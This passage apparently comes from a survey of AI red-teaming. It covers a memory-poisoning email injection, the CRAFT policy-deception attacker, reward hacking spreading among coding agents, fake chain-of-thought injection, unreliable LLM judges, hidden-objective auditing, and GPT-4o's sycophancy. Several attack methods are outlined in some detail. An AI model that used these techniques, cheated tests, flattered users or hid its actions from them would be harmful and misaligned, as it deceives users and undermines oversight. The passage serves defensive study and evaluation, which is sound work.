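Weaknesses that seem minor on their own can also combine. *When Claws Remember but Do Not Tell* (2026) demonstrates this on a real OpenClaw installation running GPT-5.4. Three of the agent's four unread emails were ordinary. The fourth came from an attacker but looked like a routine note the owner had sent to themselves.

When the user asked for a summary of the important emails, the agent copied text from the attacker's email into its permanent profile of the user and left that email out of the summary. The chat showed messages but not file changes, so the user had no sign that anything had happened.

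Most of these steps would be reasonable in another setting. An assistant should remember its owner's notes and leave trivial emails out of a summary, and few people want to see every file operation in a chat. A tester who examined one behaviour at a time could easily approve all of them. The harm comes from the combination, and it may not appear until the agent uses the false memory in a later conversation.

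The researchers ran this attack on their own installation with an emulated mail server, so they did not find a flaw in a company's live service. The attack does show that testers of such products need to compare what arrived in the inbox with what the agent told the user and what it stored. They also need to know which notes the owner really wrote.

### Agents with a written policy

Many companies have written rules for their customer-service staff, and an automated attacker can use them. *Effective Red-Teaming of Policy-Adherent Agents* (Nakash, Kour and colleagues, 2025) describes CRAFT, an attack system from IBM that reads the policy before it starts a conversation. One component picks out the rules relevant to a request, another plans a deception, a third lists facts the attacker should avoid mentioning, and a fourth talks to the agent.

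Suppose a customer's plans change and they want to cancel a cheap ticket, but the policy forbids canceling it for that reason. CRAFT might write that the customer has insurance and a medical reason, and leave out the ticket type. The agent has a tool to cancel the flight, so the attack works if the agent accepts the story.

To build the test, Nakash and colleagues adapted an existing benchmark of airline tasks, which lists the correct actions for each request. They ran an agent that had no policy on the same requests and compared its actions with that list:

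candidate violations = actions without the policy − correct actions under the policy

The minus sign means leaving out any action that also appears on the correct list. The researchers then checked the remaining actions by hand, because an action can differ from the list without breaking an important rule. Of the 50 original tasks, 20 involved a request that would break the policy.

The table shows how different attackers did on these 20 scenarios, with four attempts at each. GPT-4o played both the attacker and the airline's agent.

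| Attacker | Attempts that succeeded | Scenario coverage after four attempts |
|---|---|---|
| CRAFT | 70% | 85% |
| CRAFT without the policy analysis | 55% | 75% |
| Emotional pressure | 50% | 65% |
| Simulated customer using no special tactics | 42.5% | 60% |
| Well-known generic jailbreak | 35% | 50% |

The generic jailbreak did worse than simply asking, though with only 80 attempts per attacker, that difference could be chance. Testing with the jailbreak clearly gave no useful idea of what a cunning customer could do. CRAFT's lead over the jailbreak is much larger and less likely to be chance.

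Without the policy analysis, CRAFT's success rate fell by 15 percentage points, but it still succeeded in more than half its attempts because it had a goal, such as cancelling a particular flight. The judge, however, could not have recognised any failures without the list of forbidden actions, because a program with no policy cannot distinguish an improper cancellation from good service.

Nakash and colleagues also tested a simple rule in an online shop, which required the agent to verify a customer's identity before taking sensitive actions. GPT-4o broke the rule in 2.5 per cent of CRAFT's attempts, but the open-weight model Qwen2.5 70B broke it in 31.7 per cent. GPT-4o may have done better in the shop than at the airline because the shop agent had a tool for checking identity, whereas the airline agent often had to judge a customer's story.

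Reminding agents of the relevant rules before every reply reduced CRAFT's success, but CRAFT still succeeded in more than 80 per cent of scenarios within four attempts, averaged over five models. The models are now old, and CRAFT had the full policy document, which a real customer might not have. On the other hand, a determined fraudster would apply lessons from one conversation to the next, which CRAFT didn't do.

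CRAFT and GPT-Red are both good at breaking rules that somebody has identified for them. The fourth prediction concerns rules that nobody has supplied. It is largely untested for AI agents because few studies have given people and programs the same open-ended deployment to explore. The best indirect evidence is still the mixed record of AI agents on business-logic flaws in web applications.

### When agents copy one another

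Some failures depend on how other agents behave. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) studied reward hacking, which means cheating on a task to pass an automated check. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test that expected a wrong answer, so correct code would fail it. The instructions forbade any special treatment of the tests and told agents to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. An agent counted as cheating if it made the faulty test pass anyway.

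When agents based on GPT-5.6 Luna worked alone, 7 per cent cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams of 4 or 16, where each could read the code its teammates had submitted in the previous round, labelled as accepted or rejected. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94 per cent cheated, compared with 4 per cent of those that saw only honest work.

A third of the agents in teams cheated in the first round, without an outsider to start it and before there was anything to copy. Vaid traced this to one sentence in the team instructions, which said that the system would accept code that passed the visible tests. The agents apparently took this harmless description of how the system worked as permission to cheat. When agents working alone received the same sentence, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents that had an empty record and no such sentence.

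Catching the cheats gave limited protection. In one experiment, an AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them cheated too. Agents can still learn from a rejected cheat how to pass the test. Warnings from an honest teammate worked better if they came early. After a warning, 20 per cent of agents copied an unlabelled cheat, while 82 per cent copied one the system had already accepted.

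Vaid also built networks of 256 agents in which each could see the work of six neighbours, and planted one cheat in each network. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44 per cent cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the rest. None of the 3,055 agents in these networks cheated on a second problem. In another experiment, however, agents that had seen an accepted cheat were more than twice as likely as others to cheat on their next problem if they stayed in the same conversation. Most of that difference disappeared when a fresh agent took over with only written notes.

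Models varied a great deal. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat, but this may not hold for other models from the same company or in other settings. Vaid cites an experiment by Hu and colleagues in which the earlier Claude Opus 4.7 copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did.

Vaid chose to study whether cheating spreads, defined what counted as a cheat and planted the first one in most of the experiments. Programs then ran 20,111 agent sessions, far more than people could have set up and watched by hand. A program also flagged likely cheats, and language models checked them without being given the experimental condition. In the first experiment, only 78 per cent of the program's flags were correct, but after a revision at least 99 per cent were.

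All the tasks were programming problems with one faulty test, so the rates may be quite different in other kinds of work. Still, a developer that tested GPT-5.6 Luna only when it worked alone would have had little warning of how it behaved in a team. Vaid recommends that evaluations let agents see one another's graded work, and that systems accept code only after it passes tests the agents cannot see.

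## Can a program recognise a failure nobody described to it?

In Vaid's experiments, as in most tests where automated attackers did well, somebody had told the judge what to look for. Noticing a failure nobody has described is harder, and web scanners did worst at it. Judges make mistakes even about failures described in detail, and an attacker that practises against a judge can learn to exploit those mistakes.

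### Judging a known failure

Programmatic checks suit failures that leave a definite trace. In the contest that Dziemian and colleagues describe, a program compared the agent's tool calls with a pattern written for each scenario, such as a call that marks one particular email as read. Such a check takes little compute and always gives the same result on the same record. But it detects only the action specified in the pattern. If an injection led the agent to delete the email instead, the pattern wouldn't match, even though the user would be worse off.

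It is harder to write a pattern that detects whether a reply hides an attack from the user, so 34 of the 41 scenarios used a language model as a judge, usually alongside the program. The model received a description of the scenario, one to three criteria, and the conversation with the injected text removed. It scored the agent's last turn from 0 to 10 on each criterion, and an attack passed only if every score was above 7. The organisers chose that threshold from experience in earlier contests and did not tune it on the new data, so it is unclear how many rulings a slightly different threshold would have changed.

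Programmatic checks can also be wrong. AgentDojo's automatic evaluation failed in some cases during the contest Nasr and colleagues ran, and human judges had to settle appeals. The appeals probably corrected only successful attacks that had been scored as failures, because contestants had no reason to appeal an undeserved success.

Researchers usually test a model judge by comparing its rulings with people's. For JailbreakBench, Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues (2024) had three experts label 300 answers from chat models. The best judge they tried, Llama 3 70B, agreed with the majority of the experts on 90.7 per cent of the answers. It missed 5.5 per cent of the real jailbreaks and wrongly flagged 11.6 per cent of the other answers.

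A judge that does well on one set of answers may do badly on another. In *Know Thy Judge* (2025), Eiras and colleagues found that changing the style of answers could increase a judge's miss rate for harmful ones by as much as 24 percentage points. When the researchers altered answers to fool the judges, some judges marked every harmful one as safe. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared judges with 6,642 human-verified labels and found that their performance often fell to near chance as the attacks and target models varied. Judges' mistakes also inflated the reported success of some attacks. This is a serious problem for red-teaming, because a new jailbreak often works by making the target answer in an unusual form.

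### Rare failures and false alarms

Even a fairly accurate judge produces mostly false alarms when real failures are rare. Suppose that 10,000 attempts contain 50 real failures, which is about the rate at which contestants' attacks succeeded on Claude Opus 4.5. The judge catches 90 per cent of the real failures and wrongly flags 2 per cent of the other attempts:

real failures flagged = 50 × 0.90 = 45

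false alarms = 9,950 × 0.02 = 199

share of flags that are real = 45 / (45 + 199) ≈ 0.18

The judge reports 244 failures, nearly five times the true number, and only 18 per cent of its reports are correct. It still classifies 98 per cent of all attempts correctly, but overall accuracy is a poor guide here because a judge that never reported a failure would be right 99.5 per cent of the time. With the error rates that Llama 3 70B had on JailbreakBench, about 47 of some 1,200 reports, or 4 per cent, would be real failures.

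People could check the 244 reports in a day or two and throw out most of the false alarms. The five failures the judge missed are much harder to find, because they are scattered among the 9,756 attempts it passed as harmless.

In Dziemian and colleagues' contest, the contestants did some of this sorting themselves. They saw the agent's response before deciding whether to submit an attack for judging, and submitted only about 68,000 of their 272,000 attempts. The judges accepted 8,648 of these, or 13 per cent. If 13 per cent of the attempts that reach a judge are real successes, the judge in the example would be right in about 87 per cent of its reports. A fully automated attacker lacks this sorting unless its developers add another program to do it.

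The problem is worst for the most resistant models. When Wallace and colleagues replayed the saved human attacks on GPT-5.6, the automatic grader marked only one as successful, and a person who inspected it found that the attack had failed.

### Attackers that exploit the judge

The example above assumes that the judge's mistakes don't depend on the attacker. But an adaptive attacker keeps whatever attacks score well, including those that fool only the judge. This is the same reward hacking that Vaid studied in coding agents.

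Nasr and colleagues trained an attacker against StruQ, a defence meant to stop a model from following instructions hidden in data. The attacker had to make the target produce a chosen phrase, and its score depended on the probability the target assigned to that phrase. In one version, the attacker could write both the phrase and the text around it. It soon learned to repeat a string many times, because language models tend to continue a repetition. This raised its score but revealed almost nothing about whether StruQ worked.

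Some of OpenAI's attacker models found similar loopholes in programmatic checks. In one task, the target's instructions banned emojis, symbols and pictograms. The attacker asked for a reply in Chinese, and the grading program counted the Chinese characters as a violation. Wallace and colleagues say their attackers commonly exploit ambiguous cases like this. Such attacks can help a developer find unclear rules, but few people would call a reply in Chinese a security failure.

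With jailbreaks, an attacker could use another loophole by putting the forbidden material in its own message and asking the target to translate it. The answer would look harmful but tell the user nothing new. OpenAI therefore rejected such attacks during training, along with any that did not resemble a plausible conversation.

People had to think of these loopholes before a program could look for them. Nasr and colleagues advise researchers to read the attacks as well as watch the score. Otherwise, a developer may collect many attacks on its own grading program.

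### Finding an objective nobody disclosed

Auditing games test whether an investigator can find a failure without a description of it. One group trains a model to have a hidden flaw, and another tries to identify the flaw. In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic gave a model the hidden objective of getting high scores from reward models, the programs that rate a chatbot's answers during training.

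The researchers first trained the model on invented documents describing 52 biases that reward models supposedly had, such as a preference for recipes containing chocolate. They then trained it to exploit most of these biases, and it began to exploit the rest without further training. Someone who asked for a recipe might therefore have noticed out-of-place chocolate, but that alone would not have revealed the objective behind it.

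Four teams investigated the model without knowing its objective or how Anthropic had trained it. Three had access to the model's weights and training data, and all three found the objective. They talked to the model, searched the training data, and examined the model's internal activity. The fourth team, like most outside red-teamers, could only talk to the model, and it did not find the objective.

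This shows that people can recognise an undescribed failure when they can see how it arose. But the training data contained documents about the biases the model was exploiting, and a real developer's data may contain no such documents. The game is also weak evidence about what people can do from outside, because only one team had to work that way.

Anthropic then tried AI agents on the same model. In *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025), Bricken, Wang and colleagues describe an investigator agent that could chat with the model, analyse data and examine the model's internal activity. The agent found the hidden objective in 13 per cent of single investigations. When another agent combined the findings of many investigations, the success rate rose to 42 per cent.

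Combining findings helps because different investigations follow different leads. If each has an independent 13 per cent chance of finding the correct answer, there is about a 50 per cent chance that at least one of five will find it. Somebody must still pick that answer out from the rest. In a hacking contest, retrieving a flag confirms that the entrant has succeeded, but there is no equivalent confirmation for a hidden objective.

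A second agent in the same work did better at an easier task. It wrote tests for behaviours that had been described to it, and those tests distinguished models with the behaviour from ordinary models 88 per cent of the time. The tasks and models differed, so the gap between 13 and 88 per cent doesn't precisely measure how much a description helps. But the gap fits the results from AnonVul, where agents failed most often at working out the rule.

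A third agent held many conversations with models whose instructions gave them odd habits, and it found seven of the ten habits. The habits were probably easier to find than the reward-model objective because each showed up directly in the model's behaviour.

*AuditBench* (2026) provides a larger test, with 56 models that cover 14 kinds of hidden behaviour, such as flattering users or secretly favouring a country. The models were also trained to deny these behaviours when asked. An investigating agent did best with tools that used other models to write varied prompts for the target and needed no access to the target's internals. Some tools that produced useful evidence when tested alone did not help the agent find more of the behaviours. Getting evidence of a flaw and working out what it means therefore seem to be separate problems for agents, as they were for web scanners.

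Models were also easier to audit when they had learned the planted behaviour from invented documents than when they had learned it from examples of the behaviour itself. Success on these benchmarks may therefore be a poor predictor of success at finding flaws that arise by accident during ordinary training.

Other tools help people explore without specifying every failure in advance. Petri, which Anthropic released as open-source software in October 2025, uses one model to play the users and simulate the tools around a target model, and a second to score the resulting conversations on a set list of traits, such as deception and flattery. A person starts each investigation with a short written instruction and does not need to predict the exact failure, but somebody must have thought of its general kind.

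OpenAI had tried something similar a year earlier. *Advancing red teaming with people and AI* describes using GPT-4T to suggest goals for an automated attacker. Given a broad category such as illicit advice, the model proposed specific requests, such as how to steal a car. This makes it easy to extend a list of failures, but people still chose the category.

So programs can sometimes recognise a failure nobody has described to them, which counts against the strongest form of the fourth prediction. But they do it unreliably, and in these experiments the investigator is told there is something to find. On an ordinary model, an investigator would also have to decide whether an odd habit matters.

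### GPT-4o's flattery

A failure at OpenAI showed how hard that decision can be. An update to GPT-4o, released on 25 April 2025, made ChatGPT excessively flattering. It validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged them to act impulsively. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April.

*Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company's own account, explains why OpenAI released the update. OpenAI's automated evaluations generally looked good, and so did a small trial with users, but some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. None of the tests OpenAI used to decide whether to release a model measured sycophancy, the technical name for this kind of flattery. The company went ahead because of the positive results, and later called that the wrong decision.

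OpenAI says that its hands-on testing did not explicitly flag sycophancy, and that some testers were more concerned about changes in the model's tone and style. These testers had noticed something that no program was looking for, but they had not worked out exactly what it was. Their unease would have been more useful if somebody had turned it into a specific question and tested it.

The users in the trial were also human, and they liked the update. People enjoy flattering answers, so asking users which version they prefer can hide this failure. The expert testers may have done better because they had used many versions of the model and were judging whether it behaved as it should. The case supports having experienced testers examine a model without a checklist, but it doesn't show that people in general recognise such failures.

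This failure also resembles the tungsten cube and the coupon. Encouraging a user is often right, and most judges would see a single warm reply as harmless. The problem was how often the model encouraged users and what it was responding to when it did. Once OpenAI had described the failure, it could write an automated evaluation for it, and it said it would use such tests when deciding on releases.

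### Do programs invent attacks?

Automated attackers have become better at finding new ways to cause known failures, which is a different skill from recognising an unknown failure. OpenAI reported in 2024 that such attackers often repeated known strategies or produced new ones that did not work.

The automated search that Nasr and colleagues ran in 2025 mostly found variations on existing ideas. Without specific guidance, it tried encoded text, several languages, poems, computer code and fake system logs. The researchers did not notice a completely new strategy in these attacks, although they say they looked only briefly. Many of the attacks worked, so an attacker doesn't need a new strategy to break a defence.

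OpenAI makes a stronger claim for GPT-Red in its announcement, crediting an early version with finding a novel class of direct prompt injection called the fake chain of thought. A chain of thought is the working a reasoning model writes for itself before it answers, and GPT-Red's later attacks imitated it. The company's researchers had not seen this type of attack before, according to Fast Feed's copy of an *MIT Technology Review* article.

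People found the same trick, which *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) calls CoT Forgery. A model receives its instructions, the user's messages, outside documents and its own reasoning as one stream of text, with tags to mark which is which. Ye and colleagues found that the trick works because models often judge the source of a passage by its style and ignore the tag. When they rephrased the forged reasoning to keep its argument but remove the target's characteristic style, the success rate fell from 61 to 10 per cent. The quality of the argument hardly mattered, since absurd justifications succeeded 60 per cent of the time and plausible ones 63 per cent.

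Fake reasoning was also the human contestants' most successful strategy against agents. The table compares the three versions.

| | Ye and colleagues | Contestants in Dziemian and colleagues | GPT-Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who had the idea | People | People | The attacker model |
| Where the fake reasoning appears | A user's message or outside material | Outside material that an agent reads | A user's message or outside material |
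| Did the targets reason before answering? | Yes | Mostly no | Yes |
| Reported success | 60% of harmful requests, across six models | 4.3% of attempts using the strategy | Over 95% on GPT-5.1 |

The two success rates are not comparable. GPT-Red's figure matches the result of a test in the accompanying paper, which used attacks saved from a training run that had specialised in this method. The contest figure includes failed attempts by people of all abilities. Language models also labelled each contest attempt with about four strategies on average, so some of the 4.3 per cent may be due to other tricks in the same text.

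GPT-Red's published example is very close to Ye and Cui's original version. ndurner, who presented at the same event, describes Ye and Cui's entry in *Safety evaluation competition on OpenAI gpt-oss concluded*. The entry added made-up reasoning about an invented policy that let a user with a lucky coin have restricted information. GPT-Red's example also cites an invented policy, reasons about it and concludes that the target should run a command.

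The contestants' version matches less closely, because the organisers had turned off reasoning in most of the target models and there was usually no real chain of thought for the fake one to imitate. Dziemian and colleagues were unsure whether the strategy would work on models that do reason. The other two sets of results show that it can, although the details may need adapting to each model's style.

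It is unclear who found the attack first. Ye and Cui say they developed theirs in late 2025 for an OpenAI red-teaming contest (quoted in jmason.ie's *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, 2026). Tom's Hardware's *AI models handed over a cocaine recipe* reports that they won. The agent contest took place in the last quarter of 2025. OpenAI gives no date for GPT-Red's discovery. Wallace and colleagues say the attack was "independently novel" when GPT-Red found it, and they describe the work by Ye and colleagues as concurrent.

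OpenAI ran the contest that Ye and Cui won, so someone there had probably seen their version by the end of 2025, but it may not have reached GPT-Red or the people training it. GPT-Red may also have found the attack in an early training run, before the contest finished.

A related attack was already public. *Jailbreaking and Mitigation of Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2024), a survey that now covers later work, describes a 2025 method by Kuo and colleagues that altered a model's reasoning and fed it back as part of the request, which cut refusal rates from 98 per cent to below 2 per cent. That method started from reasoning the model had produced, while the later attacks invented it, but both rely on the model treating text that resembles its own reasoning as trustworthy.

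"Novel" therefore seems accurate if it means new to GPT-Red's developers, but too strong if it means that nobody had thought of it before. The discovery is still impressive, because nobody appears to have given GPT-Red the idea. In another task, GPT-Red learned to find a secret PIN by repeatedly narrowing down the possible numbers, applying a standard computing method to a language model.

None of this required GPT-Red to recognise a new kind of failure, because OpenAI had chosen the goals. If GPT-Red had found a way to make a model flatter users into bad decisions, it would have received no reward unless someone had already made that a goal.

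## How should testing be divided between people and programs?

The fifth prediction was that people and programs would find partly different failures, and that their findings would overlap less than those of two comparable teams of people. A fair test would need two such teams and a program to attack the same system. Nobody appears to have published such a test for an AI system.

Programs also differ in which flaws they find. *Snyk VulnBench JS 1.0* (2026) compares AI agents with a conventional program that scans source code. In one configuration, Claude Opus 4.6 reproduced all the scanner's findings of SQL injection and cross-site scripting, but only 8 per cent of those about resource limits and none about cross-site request forgery. Snyk, which sells the scanner, used the scanner's findings as the answer key, so these figures can't show what the scanner missed. They do suggest that replacing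 the scanner with an agent would lose some findings.

### Estimating what everyone missed

Overlap also has a more immediate use, which is to estimate how many flaws remain. Biologists estimate animal populations in this way, by a method called capture-recapture. They catch some animals, mark and release them, then make a second catch and count the marks. If half the animals in the second catch have marks, the first catch was probably about half the population. Briand, El Emam and colleagues (1997), in *Quantitative Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models to Control Software Inspections*, explain how software engineers apply this to defects. If two testers find *n*₁ and *n*₂ flaws, with *m* in common, the estimated total is

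*n*₁ × *n*₂ / *m*

In WackoPicko, the photo shop that Doupé and colleagues built, the students found 15 flaws and the scanners together found eight, all of them among the students' 15. The estimate is therefore

15 × 8 / 8 = 15

The site had 16 flaws, but both groups missed the unprotected links to high-quality photos. The estimate would still have been 15 if the site had contained 30 more flaws that neither group could find.

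The estimate is also too low when the same flaws are merely hard for both testers to find. Suppose a system has 60 easy flaws and 40 hard ones, and each tester independently finds 80 per cent of the easy ones and 10 per cent of the hard ones. Each finds about 52 flaws, about 39 of them the same, so the estimated total is about 70. Together they have found about 65, so they would expect about five more, but about 35 remain.

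Briand and colleagues tested several versions of the method on requirements documents with a known number of defects. The estimates tended to be too low, and no version was accurate enough with fewer than four inspectors. They recommend a version that allows for some defects being harder to find than others, and at least four inspectors, whereas one team of people and one program count as only two.

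If the testers specialise, the estimate can instead be too high. *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026) discusses an attempt to estimate the number of citations from two lists, one of citations by label and one of citations by name. Authors needed only one of the two, so few citations appeared on both lists, which inflated the estimate.

Finifter and Wagner's web study shows how large this effect can be. Their reviewer found 71 flaws and the Burp scanner found 39, with 19 in common, which gives an estimated total of 146. But 18 of those 19 were in a single application. For the other eight applications, the formula gives between 318 and 798 flaws, depending on how many each method found there. The two estimates contradict each other, since eight of the applications can't contain more flaws than all nine. The reviewer and the scanner were largely looking for different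 things, so their small overlap is poor evidence of hundreds of hidden flaws.

Adding a different kind of evidence can improve an estimate considerably. In *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded*, Theodoro (2026) used capture-recapture to estimate how many actions by AI agents were missing from every log. When the method used two logs that lost records in the same outages, its 95 per cent range contained the true number in only 10 of 277 test runs. Adding a record of what the agents had changed by the end of each run raised this to 269. Theodoro had excluded another 23 runs because of technical faults. In other experiments, the output gave no warning when the method's assumptions failed.

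For red-teaming, this suggests that two attackers built on the same model are a poor pair for estimating how many flaws remain unfound, since they probably share many blind spots. A person and a program may share fewer, but they may also specialise in different kinds of flaw. The overlap between their findings is therefore better used as a rough check than as a reason to stop testing.

Developers can also plant flaws to estimate how many real ones exist, an idea that Briand and colleagues trace to a researcher named Mills. If testers find eight of ten planted flaws and 20 real ones, the estimated total number of real flaws is 20 × 10 / 8 = 25. Planted flaws are often easier to find than real ones, so this estimate is also likely to be low. But if testers miss every planted flaw of one kind, the developer knows for certain that their testing can miss that kind.

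### What a clean result shows

Sometimes a test finds no failures at all. If trials are independent, the chance of seeing none in *n* trials, (1 − *p*)^*n*, falls to 5 per cent when the failure rate *p* is about 3/*n*. After 10,000 trials without a failure, a developer can therefore be 95 per cent confident that the failure rate is below

3 / 10,000 = 0.03%

That still allows up to 300 failures in a million conversations. If the judge misses half of all failures, the limit doubles.

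The limit applies only to inputs that come from the same source as the test inputs. Ten thousand ordinary purchases might never include a customer who tries the same coupon twice, but an adversary would try it deliberately. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes how experts at the UK AI Security Institute asked a chatbot in various ways for the ingredients of a biological weapon. When it declined, they used a program to send it thousands of prompts. The chatbot eventually gave them a recipe, so its first few refusals were very weak evidence that it was safe.

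The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that a red team's failure to find a risk doesn't mean the risk is low, particularly if the team had limited access or resources.

Researchers can learn more from a test that finds no failures by measuring how close each prompt came to causing one. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimated each prompt's probability of producing a harmful answer, which was often tiny but not zero. The highest probability grew as they used more prompts, and its logarithm shrank toward zero by roughly the same factor with each tenfold increase in the number of prompts.

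Suppose the worst prompt in 100 succeeds once in a million tries (10⁻⁶), and the worst in 1,000 succeeds once in 10,000 (10⁻⁴). The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4. If it keeps shrinking by a third with each tenfold increase in prompts, the worst prompt in 10,000 will succeed once in about 460 tries (an exponent of 2.67), and the worst in 100,000 once in about 60 (an exponent of 1.78). A model could therefore give no harmful answers in a test of 1,000 prompts, yet have a serious weakness that 100,000 prompts would expose.

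The method fits a line to the ten highest values in the test. When Jones and colleagues used 900 prompts to forecast the risk from 90,000, 86 per cent of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the true figure. That margin is wide, but the forecast is still more informative than a report of no failures in 900 trials. The method assumes that later prompts come from the same source as the test prompts and that attackers don't adapt, so it probably underestimates the risk from a determined attacker.

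The contestants that Dziemian and colleagues studied adapted, and their successes rose almost linearly with the number of attempts. They may still have been running out of new ideas, because the organisers removed only exact duplicates, so an attack with one word changed could count again. The largest family of nearly identical attacks accounted for 63 of the successes in the benchmark compiled afterwards. A tester deciding whether to stop should count new kinds of failure instead of successful attempts.

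### What practitioners advise

Ahmad and colleagues recommend that people explore first where no reliable benchmark exists and developers then turn the findings into automated tests. People testing the image generator DALL-E 3 found gaps in how it handled misleading images, sexual content and self-harm. OpenAI gave their prompts to GPT-4 as examples for writing many more. A classifier based on GPT-4 then checked whether the system refused each improper request or rewrote it enough to make it acceptable.

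People also had to handle the step in between. Some findings fell under no existing policy, so OpenAI had to decide whether to write a new rule or change how the model should behave. A program could repeat the test only after that decision.

Microsoft adopted automation partly because it had too many products to test by hand. The company's red team had carried out more than 80 operations by October 2024, according to *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products*. The company's open-source toolkit, PyRIT, supplies prompts, runs known attacks such as PAIR and TAP, and scores the answers. People choose which risks to investigate, design attacks on whole systems and define new kinds of harm.

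In one operation, Microsoft's testers wrote prompts in a language with little training data to discover the names of a system's internal functions. They then used an indirect prompt injection to make the system write a script that called those functions, and ran the script to extract private data. In another operation, they tested an image generator for gender bias by sending each prompt 50 times and labelling the people in the pictures by hand. A program can easily do the repetition in the second case, but the first required somebody to see how several weaknesses could be combined.

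OpenAI and Microsoft differ somewhat on how much testing people should do. Microsoft's team says that only people can assess the full range of interactions users might have with a chatbot, such as a conversation with someone in distress. The team also found that models are less reliable judges in specialised subjects such as medicine. Ahmad and colleagues at OpenAI expect automation to take over more of the work and leave people the most valuable parts. They also warn that as models become more expert, people will need more knowledge to judge their answers. Both views may be right about different parts of testing, since Microsoft's best examples involve judging failures, while GPT-Red's later successes were in searching for attacks.

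Sources agree less on what counts as red-teaming. Microsoft distinguishes it from benchmarking, which measures harms that somebody has already defined. *AI Red Teaming*, from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, treats it as part of ordinary software testing and defines it as third-party evaluation, which would exclude much of the work by Microsoft's internal team. Chouldechova and colleagues observe that automated methods blur the line between red-teaming and benchmarking. If a customer asks whether a product has been red-teamed, the developer might say yes after only replaying a fixed set of attacks.

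*Red teaming for gen AI harms*, from the UK communications regulator Ofcom, says that people can red-team with or without automated tools, and either once or repeatedly. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* (2026) argues that testing once is not enough, especially when an application's structure changes. Repeated testing is safer for agents, because a new tool or a rewritten instruction can introduce a flaw.

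Akto's *AI Red Teaming* reports that the European Union requires developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to carry out adversarial testing. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine them up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover.

### What it costs

Ahmad and colleagues call external red-teaming resource intensive and warn that smaller organisations may be unable to do it at scale. Published cost figures are hard to compare because each leaves out a large part of the total.

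| Method | Known cost | What the figure leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Web scanner, around 2009 | Free to $32,500 | Staff time to check false alarms |
| One professional on a university network, 2025 | $2,000 for up to ten hours | Supervision by the researchers |
| The agent ARTEMIS on the same network | $18 to $59 an hour | Building the agent and checking its false reports |
| Contest by Dziemian and colleagues | $40,000 in prizes for about 272,000 attempts | Model fees, organisers' time and contestants' unpaid hours |
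| Automated search for a universal jailbreak, 2025 | $330 | Months of development and a jailbreak that people had already found |

The contest's prizes came to about 15 cents per attempt, or $4.63 per successful attack. Paying 464 people by the hour would have cost far more. Automation saves the most money when a developer expects to repeat a test many times. For a single test of an unfamiliar product, hiring skilled people for a few days may cost less than building an automated attacker.

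### An agent that gives refunds

An invented example shows how the work might be divided. An online shop has an agent that reads customers' messages, looks up their orders and issues refunds. The shop's policy allows a refund within 30 days of delivery, to the card used to pay for the order.

People start by exploring. A customer-service employee and an experienced red-teamer spend two days with a copy of the agent, connected to a fake payment system. They find that a customer who asks for a refund by email and again in the chat gets paid twice. They also find that someone who knows an order number can have the refund sent to a different card, and that the agent adds store credit if a customer stays angry after a full refund.

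The agent also gives a late refund to a customer who says they were in hospital. The shop's manager considers the first three cases failures but is happy with the fourth, because staff often make such exceptions. A program that checked only the written policy would have wrongly counted the late refund as a failure.

The developer then turns the manager's decisions into checks on the payment and order records:

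- The refunds and store credit for an order never add up to more than the customer paid.
- Every refund goes to the card that paid.
- Every refund after 30 days has an exception approved by a named member of staff.

The first check isn't specific to email or chat, so it can catch other ways of getting paid twice that nobody has thought of. A check that only looked for two uses of the refund tool would miss the store credit. Because the checks examine records, they also work when the agent tells a customer it has refused a refund but pays it anyway.

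The shop should also build the first two rules into its payment software, which could then block a wrong payment even if someone had persuaded the agent to make it. The third rule is harder to enforce completely, because the agent might pass on a false story that leads an employee to approve an exception.

Next, programs search for ways to break the rules. An attacker model gets the policy and the three checks, and has 500 conversations to try to break each one. Every conversation starts with a fresh copy of the shop's records. The attacker should earn extra reward for attacks unlike its earlier ones, as in OpenAI's 2024 research, or it may use the same trick every time. The developer repeats the search with the same budget whenever the model, its instructions, its tools or the policy changes.

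Another program replays every attack that has worked before, several times each because the agent's replies vary. *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) similarly supports using fixed tests to compare systems but says a red team should also discover new failures. A third program sends ordinary requests, many of them for valid refunds, because an agent that refused everybody would pass all three checks.

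If 600 ordinary requests produce no wrong refund, the upper limit on the failure rate is 3/600, or 0.5 per cent. A shop with 20,000 such requests a month could still make up to 100 mistakes. We can learn little about fraudsters from this limit, and the attacker model's results are a better guide to them.

People then return to testing whatever the program has no check for. They might ask whether the agent is less helpful to customers who write poor English, or whether it wrongly tells them they have no legal right to a refund. They read some of the conversations that passed every check as well as those that failed. If they find a new kind of failure, the manager decides on a rule and the developer adds a check for it. The human testers should explore before seeing the program's latest findings, so that any overlap comes from independent searches.

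### What to publish with the result

A success rate means little unless readers know how the testers obtained it. *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists the make-up of the red team, its instructions, the number of attack rounds and the model's access to tools among the things that can change the outcome. A useful account of a test would state at least the following:

- **Attacker:** who the people were and what they were told to do, or which model attacked and whether it had special training.
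- **Access:** which version of the system they attacked, with which safeguards, and whether they could see its reasoning, its scores or a practice copy.
- **Budget:** the number of attempts at each scenario, the turns allowed in each attempt, and the hours or money spent.
- **Judge:** what counted as a failure, who or what decided, and how often people disagreed with a sample of those decisions.
- **Success:** both the success rate per attempt and the scenario coverage.

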